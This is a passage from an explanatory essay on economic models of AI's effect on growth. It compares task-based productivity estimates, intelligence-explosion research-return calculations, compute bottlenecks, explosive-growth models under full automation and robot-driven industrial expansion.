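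The simple formula slightly overstates the gain in the extreme scenario, because Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes and this one is large. As AI makes some tasks cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on them, so further savings on those tasks add less to the overall gain. Korinek and colleagues therefore solve the full model, in which this effect cuts the gain from 14.4 to about 12.2 log points. Faster research adds back less than half a log point.

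Growth in the model speeds up toward 2030 because *m*, *d* and *a* all rise at the same time. In the extreme scenario's equations, their product doubles from 0.12 to 0.24 during 2029. About half of the total effect on TFP therefore arrives in 2029, the year the 15.4% refers to. AI adds 6.3 points to TFP growth in that year, whereas MIT Stone Center spreads the gain over the six years from 2024 and gets 2.1 points a year.

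### Why GDP rises more than TFP

In all three scenarios GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP, mainly because the economy has more capital. In the substantial scenario the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would have been. Capital earns a little over 40% of income, so the extra capital adds about 5.4 points to output, on top of 3 points from TFP. Higher unemployment subtracts about half a point, leaving GDP roughly 8% higher.

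Some of the extra capital is the ordinary investment of a richer economy, and the rest comes from automation. If AI helps a lawyer review contracts faster, TFP rises but the lawyer still does the work. If AI reviews the contracts alone, the firm needs computers to run it. Once the lawyer finds another job, output rises, even if the AI costs almost as much as the lawyer did and TFP therefore hardly changes. This is why the share of AI use that replaces workers affects GDP in the model but does not appear in the formula for TFP. That share is 50% in the modest scenario, 75% in the substantial one and 90% in the extreme one.

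The model also quantifies worker displacement, which *AI 2027* leaves vague. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9% and GDP is 32.4% above the no-AI path. If wages in office and professional jobs adjusted immediately, fewer people would be out of work and GDP would be 36.6% above that path. If wages adjusted very slowly, the gain would be 29.2%.

Growth from extra capital benefits people less than growth from TFP, because someone has to consume less now to pay for the new data centers. Acemoglu notes that the additional GDP from such investment does not make consumers better off.

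### Where the capital would come from

The amount of new capital depends on how strongly investors respond to higher returns. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what owners can charge for its use. They reran the two larger scenarios with values other than 3%.

| Extra capital per 1% rise in its rental price | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme | Extra capital, extreme |
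|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4% | 21.3% | 33.5% |
| 3% (main case) | 8.3% | 32.4% | 56.3% |
| 6% | 9.1% | 37.2% | 67.1% |
| Unlimited | 10.0% | 43.3% | 82.2% |

The extreme scenario's GDP gain ranges from 21% to 43%, although the AI is the same. The average wage varies even more, from 9% below the no-AI path in the top row to 30% above it in the bottom row.

Converting the last column into dollars suggests that even this range may start too high. In the model, the capital stock without AI is about 3.5 times annual GDP. *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Brown 2026) puts GDP on the no-AI path at $33.6 trillion in January 2030, so the capital stock would be about $117 trillion. Increasing it by 56% would require another $66 trillion, more than two years of current US GDP, within three and a half years of the scenarios diverging. That is about $19 trillion a year, more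 than 40 times what Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together invested in 2025. Even the top row requires an extra $39 trillion.

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their main value is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because AI mostly needs computing equipment, which companies can build in a year or two with money from around the world. The sum would also be smaller if most of the new capital were chips. The model has only one kind of capital, which loses 5% of its value a year. Chips last only a few years and must earn back their price faster, so a given income from them corresponds to a smaller stock. But companies would have to replace them sooner, and the model doesn't account for whether the economy could produce all this equipment.

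Even if AI did 30% of the economy's work by 2030, a GDP gain of a third would therefore be doubtful. With no extra capital, the gain would be at most about 13%, which is the rise in TFP.

### Which inputs are measurements

Only the model's starting point in mid-2026 is based on measurements, and some of those are rough. The initial *m* of 0.14 is the estimate from Claude use, which may be too low because people also use other companies' AI. For *d*, Korinek and colleagues started from a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. Those firms employed 32% of workers, but they used AI for only a few tasks, and not every time they did those tasks, so the researchers settled on 0.10, largely by judgment.

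The initial gain per task, 0.30 to 0.45 depending on the scenario, is based on trials in real workplaces. An estimate from conversations with Claude was much higher, at 1.6, which would make people about five times as productive at those tasks. But users choose which tasks to bring to a chatbot, and the conversations may not capture the time they spend checking its answers, so the lower numbers are more credible for work in general.

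All the values for 2030 are assumptions. These estimates imply that people did about 1.4% of the economy's work with AI in mid-2026 (0.14 × 0.10). By the start of 2030, that share would have to triple for the modest scenario, rise almost ninefold for the substantial one and 21-fold for the extreme one. The range for *m* has some support because it spans published ratings of what AI could do, but nobody has comparable evidence on how fast *d* will rise.

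Multiplying also magnifies errors. If *m*, *d* and *a* are each 25% too high, the resulting TFP gain is almost twice what it should be.

An advantage of this method is that its inputs can be checked before 2030. Korinek told Brown that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, use and productivity gains are increasing. GDP will be less informative at first, because the scenarios' GDP projections barely differ before the end of 2027.

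### A one-time gain?

The main objection to this method is that it only accounts for making some tasks on a fixed list cheaper, which leaves little to gain after the first few decades. Cunningham reports that in the Penn Wharton forecast, AI raises productivity by 1.5% by 2035 and nearly 3% by 2055, but only 3.7% by 2075.

AI's boost to growth would also shrink in the extreme Anthropic scenario. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, but if their equations are extended, AI adds about 7 percentage points to TFP growth in 2030 and only about 3 in 2034. By then people use AI for nearly all cognitive work, meaning the office, professional and sales jobs that make up 62% of employment. The remaining boost comes from assuming that AI keeps getting better at tasks it already does.

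Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* lists four ways in which AI could raise productivity: it can take over tasks from workers, help workers with their tasks, make machines better at tasks they already do, and create new tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, starts from this list. Acemoglu's calculation includes only the first two ways and also leaves out faster scientific research.

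Acemoglu defends each omission. He argues that machines already do mostly physical and routine work, which overlaps little with what AI is good at, and that large scientific advances from AI are unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. He concedes that new tasks could matter more than all the cost savings, but says that AI developers are not focusing on them and that some would be harmful, such as online manipulation and cyberattacks. In a deliberately speculative example, such activities raise measured GDP by 2% while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption.

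The answer about machines is the weakest. A firm switches to AI when AI becomes slightly cheaper than a worker, so the saving is small at first and grows as the AI improves. A fixed saving of 27%, measured with tools from the early 2020s, leaves out most of that growth. The answer about science depends on the ten-year horizon, so it is reasonable for drugs and materials, which need long physical testing, but less so for software and AI research.

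Aghion and Bunel check how much these omissions matter by looking at the total effect of earlier technologies on growth, including the new products and reorganized factories that task counts ignore. Labor productivity growth in Europe was 1.3 percentage points higher during the spread of electricity in the 1920s than before the First World War. Computers and the internet added 0.8 points in the United States from 1996 to 2007. Both figures are above the 0.68 points from their task formula. If AI resembles these technologies, its effect may be about twice the formula's estimate, but not ten times.

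Aghion and Bunel agree that producing existing goods more cheaply has only a level effect, and expect a growth effect only if AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas. Baily and Kane (2026) are more hopeful. They identify two kinds of innovation that keep raising productivity for a long time: general purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving and lead to further inventions, and inventions that make research itself more efficient. They find suggestive evidence that generative AI is both.

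The objection is weaker than it sounds over the next ten years, because adoption will still be under way and a temporary gain can look just like a permanent one. It matters more for the highest projections. In the Anthropic model, if AI made all cognitive work free and investors supplied unlimited capital, output would rise about sevenfold and then stop growing, limited by the physical work that people still do. Growth of 30% a year would pass that level in under eight years. A projection of sustained explosive growth must therefore assume something this method leaves out, either research that keeps accelerating or machines that can also do the physical work.

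## When AI speeds up research

Discoveries stay useful after they are made, so faster research could keep raising output long after AI has cut the cost of today's tasks. In scenarios such as *AI 2027*, research on AI itself speeds up first. The effect of faster research on economic growth would depend on how quickly the easy discoveries run out and on whether each discovery adds to the supply of researchers.

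### The ideas equation

Economists usually model research with semi-endogenous growth theory, which Charles Jones, a co-author of the Anthropic model, introduced in 1995. Its central equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *ν* × *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β).

*A* is the stock of ideas, *R* is research input and *ν* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers contribute. It is usually at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of ideas:

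*g* = *ν* × *R*^λ / *A*^β.

If research input stays constant, *A* keeps rising and growth slows down. Steady growth therefore needs research input that grows every year.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research effort has to grow in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For the American economy as a whole, they put β at 3.1, with λ set to 1, so research effort must grow by about 3.1% a year to keep TFP growing by 1% a year. In their best-known example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, as OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) recounts.

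### When research supplies its own researchers

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort or *r*, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For the whole American economy, *r* is 1/3.1, or about 0.32.

For chips, *r* is much higher, at around 5. Research effort rose 18-fold over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, which is a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times. Ideas can get harder to find in a field that still advances very quickly. Chip progress has not accelerated without limit, because better chips do not become chip researchers, and companies had to hire and train more people.

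Full automation would remove that limit. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. If an improvement halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research input *R* is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate becomes

*g* = *c* × *A*^(λ−β),

where *c* is a constant. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the pace by 2^λ because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β because the remaining ideas are harder. If *r* is above 1, the first effect is larger and every doubling comes sooner than the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace stays constant. Below 1, progress fades even though machines do all the work.

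Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply this equation using estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put *r* at 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI research in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. On average across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, efficiency would double eight or nine times in about 17 months, and progress would then be ten times as fast as it is today.

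The λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same *r* lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The value of *r* matters much more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists further estimates of *r*, including those by Ege Erdil and colleagues from computer chess and by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden from computer vision. The last two columns below show the results of the calculation for each estimate, with λ at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months.

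| Estimate | Field | *r* | Range | Each doubling, relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 115% | Never |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 96% | 7.6 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 89% | 3.1 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 87% | 2.5 years |
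| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 72% | 1.2 years |

Four of the five ranges include values below 1, where no acceleration happens. The language-model estimate is the most relevant to current AI and also the highest.

Chan and colleagues argue that the true value could be lower because AI companies increased their computing power enormously during the years behind these estimates, and some software improvements only help at large scale. The estimates may therefore attribute to researchers progress that came from more chips. They also note that the true value could be higher, because most estimates cover only the first stage of training and miss later improvements, such as teaching a finished model to use tools. The input is also hard to measure, so Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field. Whatever its current value, *r* must eventually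 fall below 1 because computing has physical limits.

### Why the Anthropic model finds almost no effect

Korinek and colleagues use the same ideas equation and find a tiny effect. In their extreme scenario, research input in 2030 is 32% higher than without AI (0.28 in logarithms), but the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher.

Their equation describes all research in the economy, from medicine to machine tools. They set the long-run return to 0.35, based on estimates by Bloom and colleagues after converting units. A permanent increase of 0.28 in log research input therefore raises the stock of ideas by 0.35 × 0.28, or about 10%, and most of that gain takes decades to arrive. Ho and Whitfill's numbers apply only to AI software, where returns appear to be several times higher.

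The two calculations also assume very different amounts of automation. In the Anthropic model, the share of GDP that society spends on research rises slowly, but it follows the same path with or without AI. AI therefore increases research input only by making the economy richer. Research input is 32% higher because GDP is 32% higher. Chan and colleagues assume AI has replaced every AI researcher.

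Finally, the Anthropic model has no feedback from research to AI. New ideas make workers more productive, but they don't automate any tasks or make AI cheaper to run. The scenarios fix AI's abilities in advance, so those assumptions already include any gains from AI improving itself. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this and call their innovation effect a probable lower bound.

The effect in the extreme scenario is small mainly because AI adds so little research input. If research input had jumped by 32% in mid-2026 instead of rising gradually, the model's equations would put the stock of ideas about 1.7% above the no-AI path by 2030. If it had jumped tenfold, ideas would be about 36% above that path. TFP growth would rise from 1% a year to 10%, then fall to about 4% by 2030 as the easier ideas ran out. The boost would be temporary because, with returns of 0.35, growth fades unless research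 input keeps multiplying.

The results are compatible because AI software could improve ten times as fast while research in the rest of the economy barely speeds up.

### Feedback through the whole economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects the two. Its model has several research sectors, including software and computing hardware, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software helps design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more chips and research, which in turn raise output.

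Growth accelerates without end in this model if the loops together are stronger than diminishing returns. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by the same four economists, gives the same condition in dollars: each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output. Whether it does depends on labor's share of income, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each research sector, and the share of tasks that AI has automated.

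If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold for explosive growth is only 13%, and automating 8% is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. Because returns to research are so high for chips, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services. In one simulation, AI automates all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity, where its equations give infinite output, within six years.

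These thresholds are strikingly low. In the Anthropic scenarios, AI takes over about 9% of workers' tasks by 2030 in the substantial case and 27% in the extreme one. The extreme scenario is thus far past the 13% threshold, yet growth there reaches 15% with no sign of a singularity. (Anton Korinek is a co-author of both papers.)

Apart from the missing feedback, the main reason is how tasks combine. The 13% figure assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough automated work can make up for any shortage of human work. The Anthropic model sets the elasticity to 0.5, so the tasks that only people can do limit the gains from automating the rest. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, though they show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The 13% and six-year figures both leave bottlenecks out.

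The paper also uses "explosive" for any growth that keeps accelerating, even from a low rate. An economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity, so passing the threshold does not imply growth of 30% a year by 2035. The paper is best read as showing that explosive growth needs much less automation than economists had assumed, provided that nothing else limits growth.

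Researchers who take the feedback loops seriously disagree about whether software alone is enough. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the economics of full automation, conclude that automating research would speed up the transformation but might not produce it alone. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on judgment, that a single loop could sustain accelerating AI progress: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The two chip loops have better odds but are slower, because they depend on plants that take years to build.

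### Computing power for experiments

AIs doing research would need chips to run on, and more chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million top researchers, if AI of that quality needed no more computing power than today's. But they would all have to share the same computers for their experiments, so if every new idea needs a large test, most of them would be waiting for computer time.

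Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how easily computing and researchers can replace each other, using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages during those years. The more a company shifted its spending toward computing in response, the easier the substitution is likely to be. If the elasticity of substitution, which measures this ease, is above 1, many more AI researchers could make up for scarce computing power. If it is below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits what they can achieve, and an intelligence explosion driven by software alone becomes implausible.

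Whitfill and Wu got two very different estimates of how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, depending on how they measured computing. Using raw computing power gives an elasticity of 2.58. But the best models have grown so much that a realistic experiment now needs far more computing than it once did. When they instead counted experiments near the size of the largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically no different from zero (a negative value makes no sense in their model). At zero, extra researchers without extra experiments would add nothing. More efficient software would not help either, because it reduces the computing needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion, so the best models become more demanding to test.

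Neither number deserves much weight. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The only figure Whitfill and Wu had for research computing was OpenAI's in 2024, which was a third of its training computing. They applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, even though the calculation is supposed to show how much such experiments matter.

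Knowing whether small experiments reliably predict what works at full size would settle the question. Human researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and millions of AI researchers might get better at it. AI companies could test how reliable the predictions are, since they know which of their small-scale findings held up in larger models.

Training time is another constraint, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software doubles in less than three months by the third doubling and in about two weeks by the ninth. To keep up that pace, companies would have to keep improving a model they had already trained or make training much faster.

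In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works out what happens if rounds of AI improvement can't get shorter. A singularity requires the time per round to shrink toward zero. If rounds stay the same length, progress can still be faster than exponential, because each round can bring a bigger improvement than the last, but it never becomes infinite. Slow training is therefore a reason to doubt the steepest growth curves, but it doesn't rule out a large acceleration.

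### Efficiency and capability

Estimates of *r* mostly describe what happens once AI does all the research. Tadepalli models the period before that, when people still do a shrinking share of the work. In that period, better software can raise AI's capability, which here means the share of research tasks it can do at all, or its efficiency, which is how much work it does per chip on those tasks.

Self-sustaining acceleration requires improvements in both AI efficiency and AI capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the tasks left to people still hold up progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks. The weaker of the two limits progress, so each needs a return above 1.

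Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by comparing two growth rates. The computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, which is 0.92 in logs. Research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86. The return is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Tadepalli estimates the return on capability from the growth of METR's time horizons. Tadepalli uses the mix of long and short tasks in METR's tests to calculate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. The estimated return is 3.45 after excluding the part of the trend that came from more computing power.

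All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random from the published ranges 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges come from noisy data on past AI development. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the draws, which is a more robust result. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the calculation would.

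The 3.45 is probably too high. It is based on the assumption that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and METR's tests consist of well-defined software and research problems. Choosing a research direction is harder to test and may be harder to automate. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an acceleration even if both returns were high. On the other hand, the model may underestimate AI's effect because it treats an AI with better judgment than any human researcher as only a more efficient researcher.

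Growth over the next decade also depends on how far above 1 the weaker return is. If it is 1.07, progress under full automation would speed up, but on the assumptions in the table it would take more than seven years to become ten times as fast.

### What AI companies have measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has some of the first data on how much research AI does. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35% (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

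Success depended heavily on the type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. This gap does not fit the assumption that a single maximum task length applies to all tasks. The low success rate on code for running models also matters for efficiency, because that code helps determine how much AI costs to run.

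Agents are already a large expense. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and that the heaviest users reached $23,000. OpenAI still describes people as central to its research.

Anthropic reports a similar trend with a different measure. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work while people gave only broad oversight. By August the share was 26%, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite.

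These shares do not translate directly into faster research. If AI takes over a share *x* of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job goes

1 / (1 − *x*)

times as fast. With *x* at 46%, that is 1.85 times. Even this is generous, because researchers have to check which tasks the agents got right and then wait for their experiments to run. The same formula gives 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Most of the speedup therefore comes near the end, and a company could automate most of its research without seeing anything like the multiplier of 50 in *AI 2027*. If success rates kept rising as they did between March and October, though, the steep part of the curve would be only a year or two away.

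A research lab can also speed up by hiring people and buying chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, therefore defines acceleration as self-sustaining only if AI alone is enough to cause it, without growth in human labor or computing power. Chan and colleagues judge that AI had not reached this point by September 2026, but that newer systems were probably getting close. Outsiders can't easily check this, because it depends on how each company divides its computing power between running AI researchers and running their experiments.

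### From AI research to medicine, energy and manufacturing

Better AI software could raise GDP by doing people's jobs or by speeding up research in other fields. According to the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), how much AI speeds up research in any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are.

Suppose a new drug takes four years of design and laboratory analysis, followed by six years of trials in patients. If AI reduced the first part to almost nothing, the drug would arrive in about six years instead of ten, making research about 1.7 times as fast. Even an AI a thousand times smarter would not shorten the trials, but it could pick better candidates for them. If two in ten candidates succeeded instead of one, the same trials would produce twice as many drugs.

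AI research is unusually easy to accelerate because an AI agent can change some code, run it and see within hours whether the result is better. In biology, feedback comes more slowly and costs more. A new battery or reactor needs prototypes, special materials and eventually a factory, and it may need a regulator's permission. Chan and colleagues, who think an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, accept that for these reasons even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much.

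The growth models mostly skip this step. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues assumes that AI automates 5% of tasks outside software. In the Anthropic model, physical work limits research throughout. The temporary jump to 10% TFP growth would require ten times as much research input in every field, including laboratory work, clinical trials and test plants as well as the thinking behind them. Software alone cannot supply that. It would also take enough machines doing physical work to matter in an economy of more than $30 trillion.

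## When machines replace labor: models of explosive growth

Most growth projections of 18%, 30% or more a year come from models in which machines can do all work, including the physical work that limits growth in the Anthropic model. These machines matter even if they are no smarter than people because, unlike human workers, they can be mass-produced.

### Why extra machines would keep paying off

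A standard description of today's economy is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6,

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labor and *A* is the level of technology. If firms double their machines but have the same number of workers, output rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or 32%. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds only 32%. A larger stock of machines also needs more replacements each year. Eventually all saving goes into replacing worn-out machines, and output grows only if technology improves or the workforce expands.

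Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe what changes if machines can fully replace workers:

*Y* = *A* × *K* + *B* × *L*.

*A* now means how many machines one machine can build in a year, and *B* is the output of one worker. Once there are many machines, the workers' part hardly matters, and doubling *K* doubles output however large *K* already is. If people save a share *s* of output and a share *δ* of capital wears out each year, the economy grows at

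*g* = *s* × *A* − *δ*.

If the capital stock is worth two years of output, *A* is 0.5. If the economy also saves 40% of output and 10% of capital wears out each year, annual growth is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 10%. The table shows other combinations at the same rate of wear.

| Share of output saved | Capital worth 2 years of output | Capital worth 1 year of output | Capital worth 6 months of output |
|---|---|---|---|
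| 20% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| 40% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 56% | 18% | 46% | 102% |
| 80% | 30% | 70% | 150% |

Full automation alone is therefore not enough for explosive growth. With 20% saved and capital worth two years of output, the economy doesn't grow unless technology improves. People would probably save more, since an investment in the first column earns 40% a year after wear. If technology also makes machines better at building machines, *A* rises and growth accelerates.

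### Workers that money can buy

The current debate largely goes back to Davidson, who argued that this feedback loop once worked through people. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, people in the richest countries began having fewer children as they got richer, which broke the loop. If AI systems could replace people, higher output would pay for more AI systems, and the loop would resume.

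In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) turned this into three separate arguments. In one, machines do both production and research, and growth accelerates if the exponent on capital plus the returns to research effort, *r*, exceeds 1. Since *r* is about 0.32 for the whole economy, the exponent on capital must exceed about 0.68. It should be close to 1 if machines do the production.

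Another of their arguments requires no new ideas at all. Suppose a company can buy a digital worker, meaning the computing power to replace one average worker, for *c* dollars. Growth is then proportional to *s* / *c*^0.7, so halving the price makes growth about 60% faster. With American figures for capital and labor, growth exceeds 30% a year if

*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate *c* at $15,000, based on chip prices and a rough estimate of how much computing a human brain does. At that price, saving 20% of output is enough.

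The $15,000 price is the weak point. If the brain does ten times as much computing as assumed, which is within the range of published estimates, the economy would have to save everything it produces. The price also excludes robot bodies. Adding a $100,000 robot for every worker would raise the required saving rate to 83%, although office work needs no robots and one robot could cover several shifts. The formula also leaves out depreciation. If chips and machines lost 30% of their value a year, the required saving rate would double to 40%, a level some East Asian countries have reached. But the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, so the argument is much stronger for 2040 than for 2030.

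The remaining argument is that AI could cause a one-time jump in output. If AI made 90% of tasks almost free and people concentrated on the other 10%, output would rise about 100-fold, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. That is growth of 58% a year if the rise takes ten years, but less than 10% a year if it takes 50. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument, partly because, when they wrote, the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million digital workers.

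They estimate about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, will occur by the end of this century. That forecast is compatible with ordinary growth until well after 2035.

### Where the 18% comes from

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate one economy under several paths of automation. When a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each year, output grows by about 2% a year. When machines can do every task, output eventually grows by 18% a year, and wages collapse shortly before full automation.

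The 18% comes from a short formula:

*g* = (*A* − *ρ* − *δ*) / *η* = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18.

Here *ρ* measures how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, and *η* measures how reluctant they are to let consumption rise steeply. The formula has no term for how intelligent the machines are, and technology stays fixed.

The 18% growth rate in the table above depends on people saving 56% of output. If they saved 40%, growth would be 10%. If capital were worth three years of output instead of two, the formula would also give about 10%. Setting *η* to 1, at the other end of the usual estimates, would double growth to 36%, but people would then have to save 92% of output. The model therefore gives good reason to expect much faster growth after full automation, but not to expect 18% in particular.

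The date is also an assumption, which Korinek and Suh based on AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AI able to do everything people can might be 5 to 20 years away. Their main scenario uses 20 years, which puts full automation in about 2044. Only their "aggressive" scenario, with full automation after five years, produces such growth before 2035.

### GATE

Epoch AI's GATE model calculates when automation happens instead of assuming a date. In the model, described in the technical paper *GATE* (2025), investment pays for chips and for research that improves chips and software. More computing power lets developers train AI that can do more tasks and run more digital workers on each task. These workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. The model has no technological progress outside AI, so nearly all the additional growth comes from the expanding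 workforce.

The model includes some obstacles to growth. One task can't easily substitute for another (the elasticity of substitution is about 0.6), and building capital quickly costs more than building it slowly. Even so, with default settings, the model's world economy grows 23% in 2027. Epoch AI calls the model's early acceleration "far too aggressive to be plausible."

The main reason for this speed is investment. The model has a single planner who knows how AI will develop and chooses investment to maximize people's consumption over time. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so the planner will pay a great deal to automate their work sooner. In 2025 the planner invests $25 trillion in AI, about a quarter of world output. The four big technology companies invested $410 billion that year, roughly one-sixtieth as much, so the default path was already far off in its first year.

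Epoch AI offers three optional add-ons that slow growth in the model. One reduces investors' return on AI research because other companies benefit from the discoveries. Another makes investors face a 50% chance that automation will stall at 30% of tasks. The third keeps displaced workers from moving to other tasks, which makes the remaining human tasks scarcer.

With all three add-ons switched on, the economy grows 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation. Epoch AI concludes that explosive growth is more robust than its researchers had expected. That conclusion is fair about whether explosive growth happens, but less so about when. The two add-ons that affect investors reduce initial AI investment only from 24% to about 15% of world output, which is still nearly 40 times what the four companies spent.

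None of the add-ons covers the time companies need to adopt AI. The model also doesn't distinguish physical from cognitive tasks, so AI can lay bricks as soon as it is generally capable enough. But the model leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, and including that would make growth faster.

### Robots that build robots

Several researchers have tried to work out how quickly a robot economy like the one in *AI 2027* could expand. They call this expansion an industrial explosion.

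The simplest calculation is how soon a robot would pay for itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) starts from a manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night, at twice the average worker's speed, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) assumes a mass-produced robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labor worth $30 an hour around the clock, which shortens the payback to six weeks.

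A robot's payback time is a poor guide to how fast the number of robots could double. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that outside investment could make the number grow faster than the robots' own earnings would allow. But the calculation has the same weakness as the car-factory comparison in *AI 2027*, because repeated doubling would require new supplier factories, machine tools and power plants. Work worth $30 an hour today would also become cheaper once robots were common.

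Forethought also looks at factories. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about half as much value as their buildings and equipment were worth. At that rate, they could reproduce their capital in roughly two years. After adjusting for round-the-clock operation and better management by AI, Forethought estimates that this capital could double in a year or less. It calls the analysis a rough research note, and the adjustments are mostly judgment. For comparison, the number of robots in the world last doubled over six years, growing 12% a year.

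Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* has the most careful version of the calculation. It uses 2017 government tables that record what each of about 400 American industries buys from the others. Steelmakers need ore and electricity, machine builders need steel, and mines need machines. Binder uses these purchases to calculate which mix of industries could reproduce itself fastest if robots did all the work. The next table shows the results as yearly growth. Each row includes the costs from the rows above it.

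| Cost included | Growth at today's operating hours | Doubling time | Growth with plants staffed day and night | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labor is free) | 84% | 1.1 years | 134% | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 75% | 1.2 years | 120% | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 67% | 1.4 years | 101% | 1.0 year |
| Construction and delivery delays | 57% | 1.5 years | 80% | 1.2 years |
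| People consume part of the output | 26% | 3.0 years | 38% | 2.2 years |

Consumption makes the largest difference, as saving did in the simpler models. Binder thinks people and governments would reinvest more than the last row assumes, because any country or company that consumed less would soon outgrow the others. Robot prices matter less. The essay says a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth much, but in the full calculation it lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years with plants staffed day and night. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets production methods change, and doublings then take only four to eight months.

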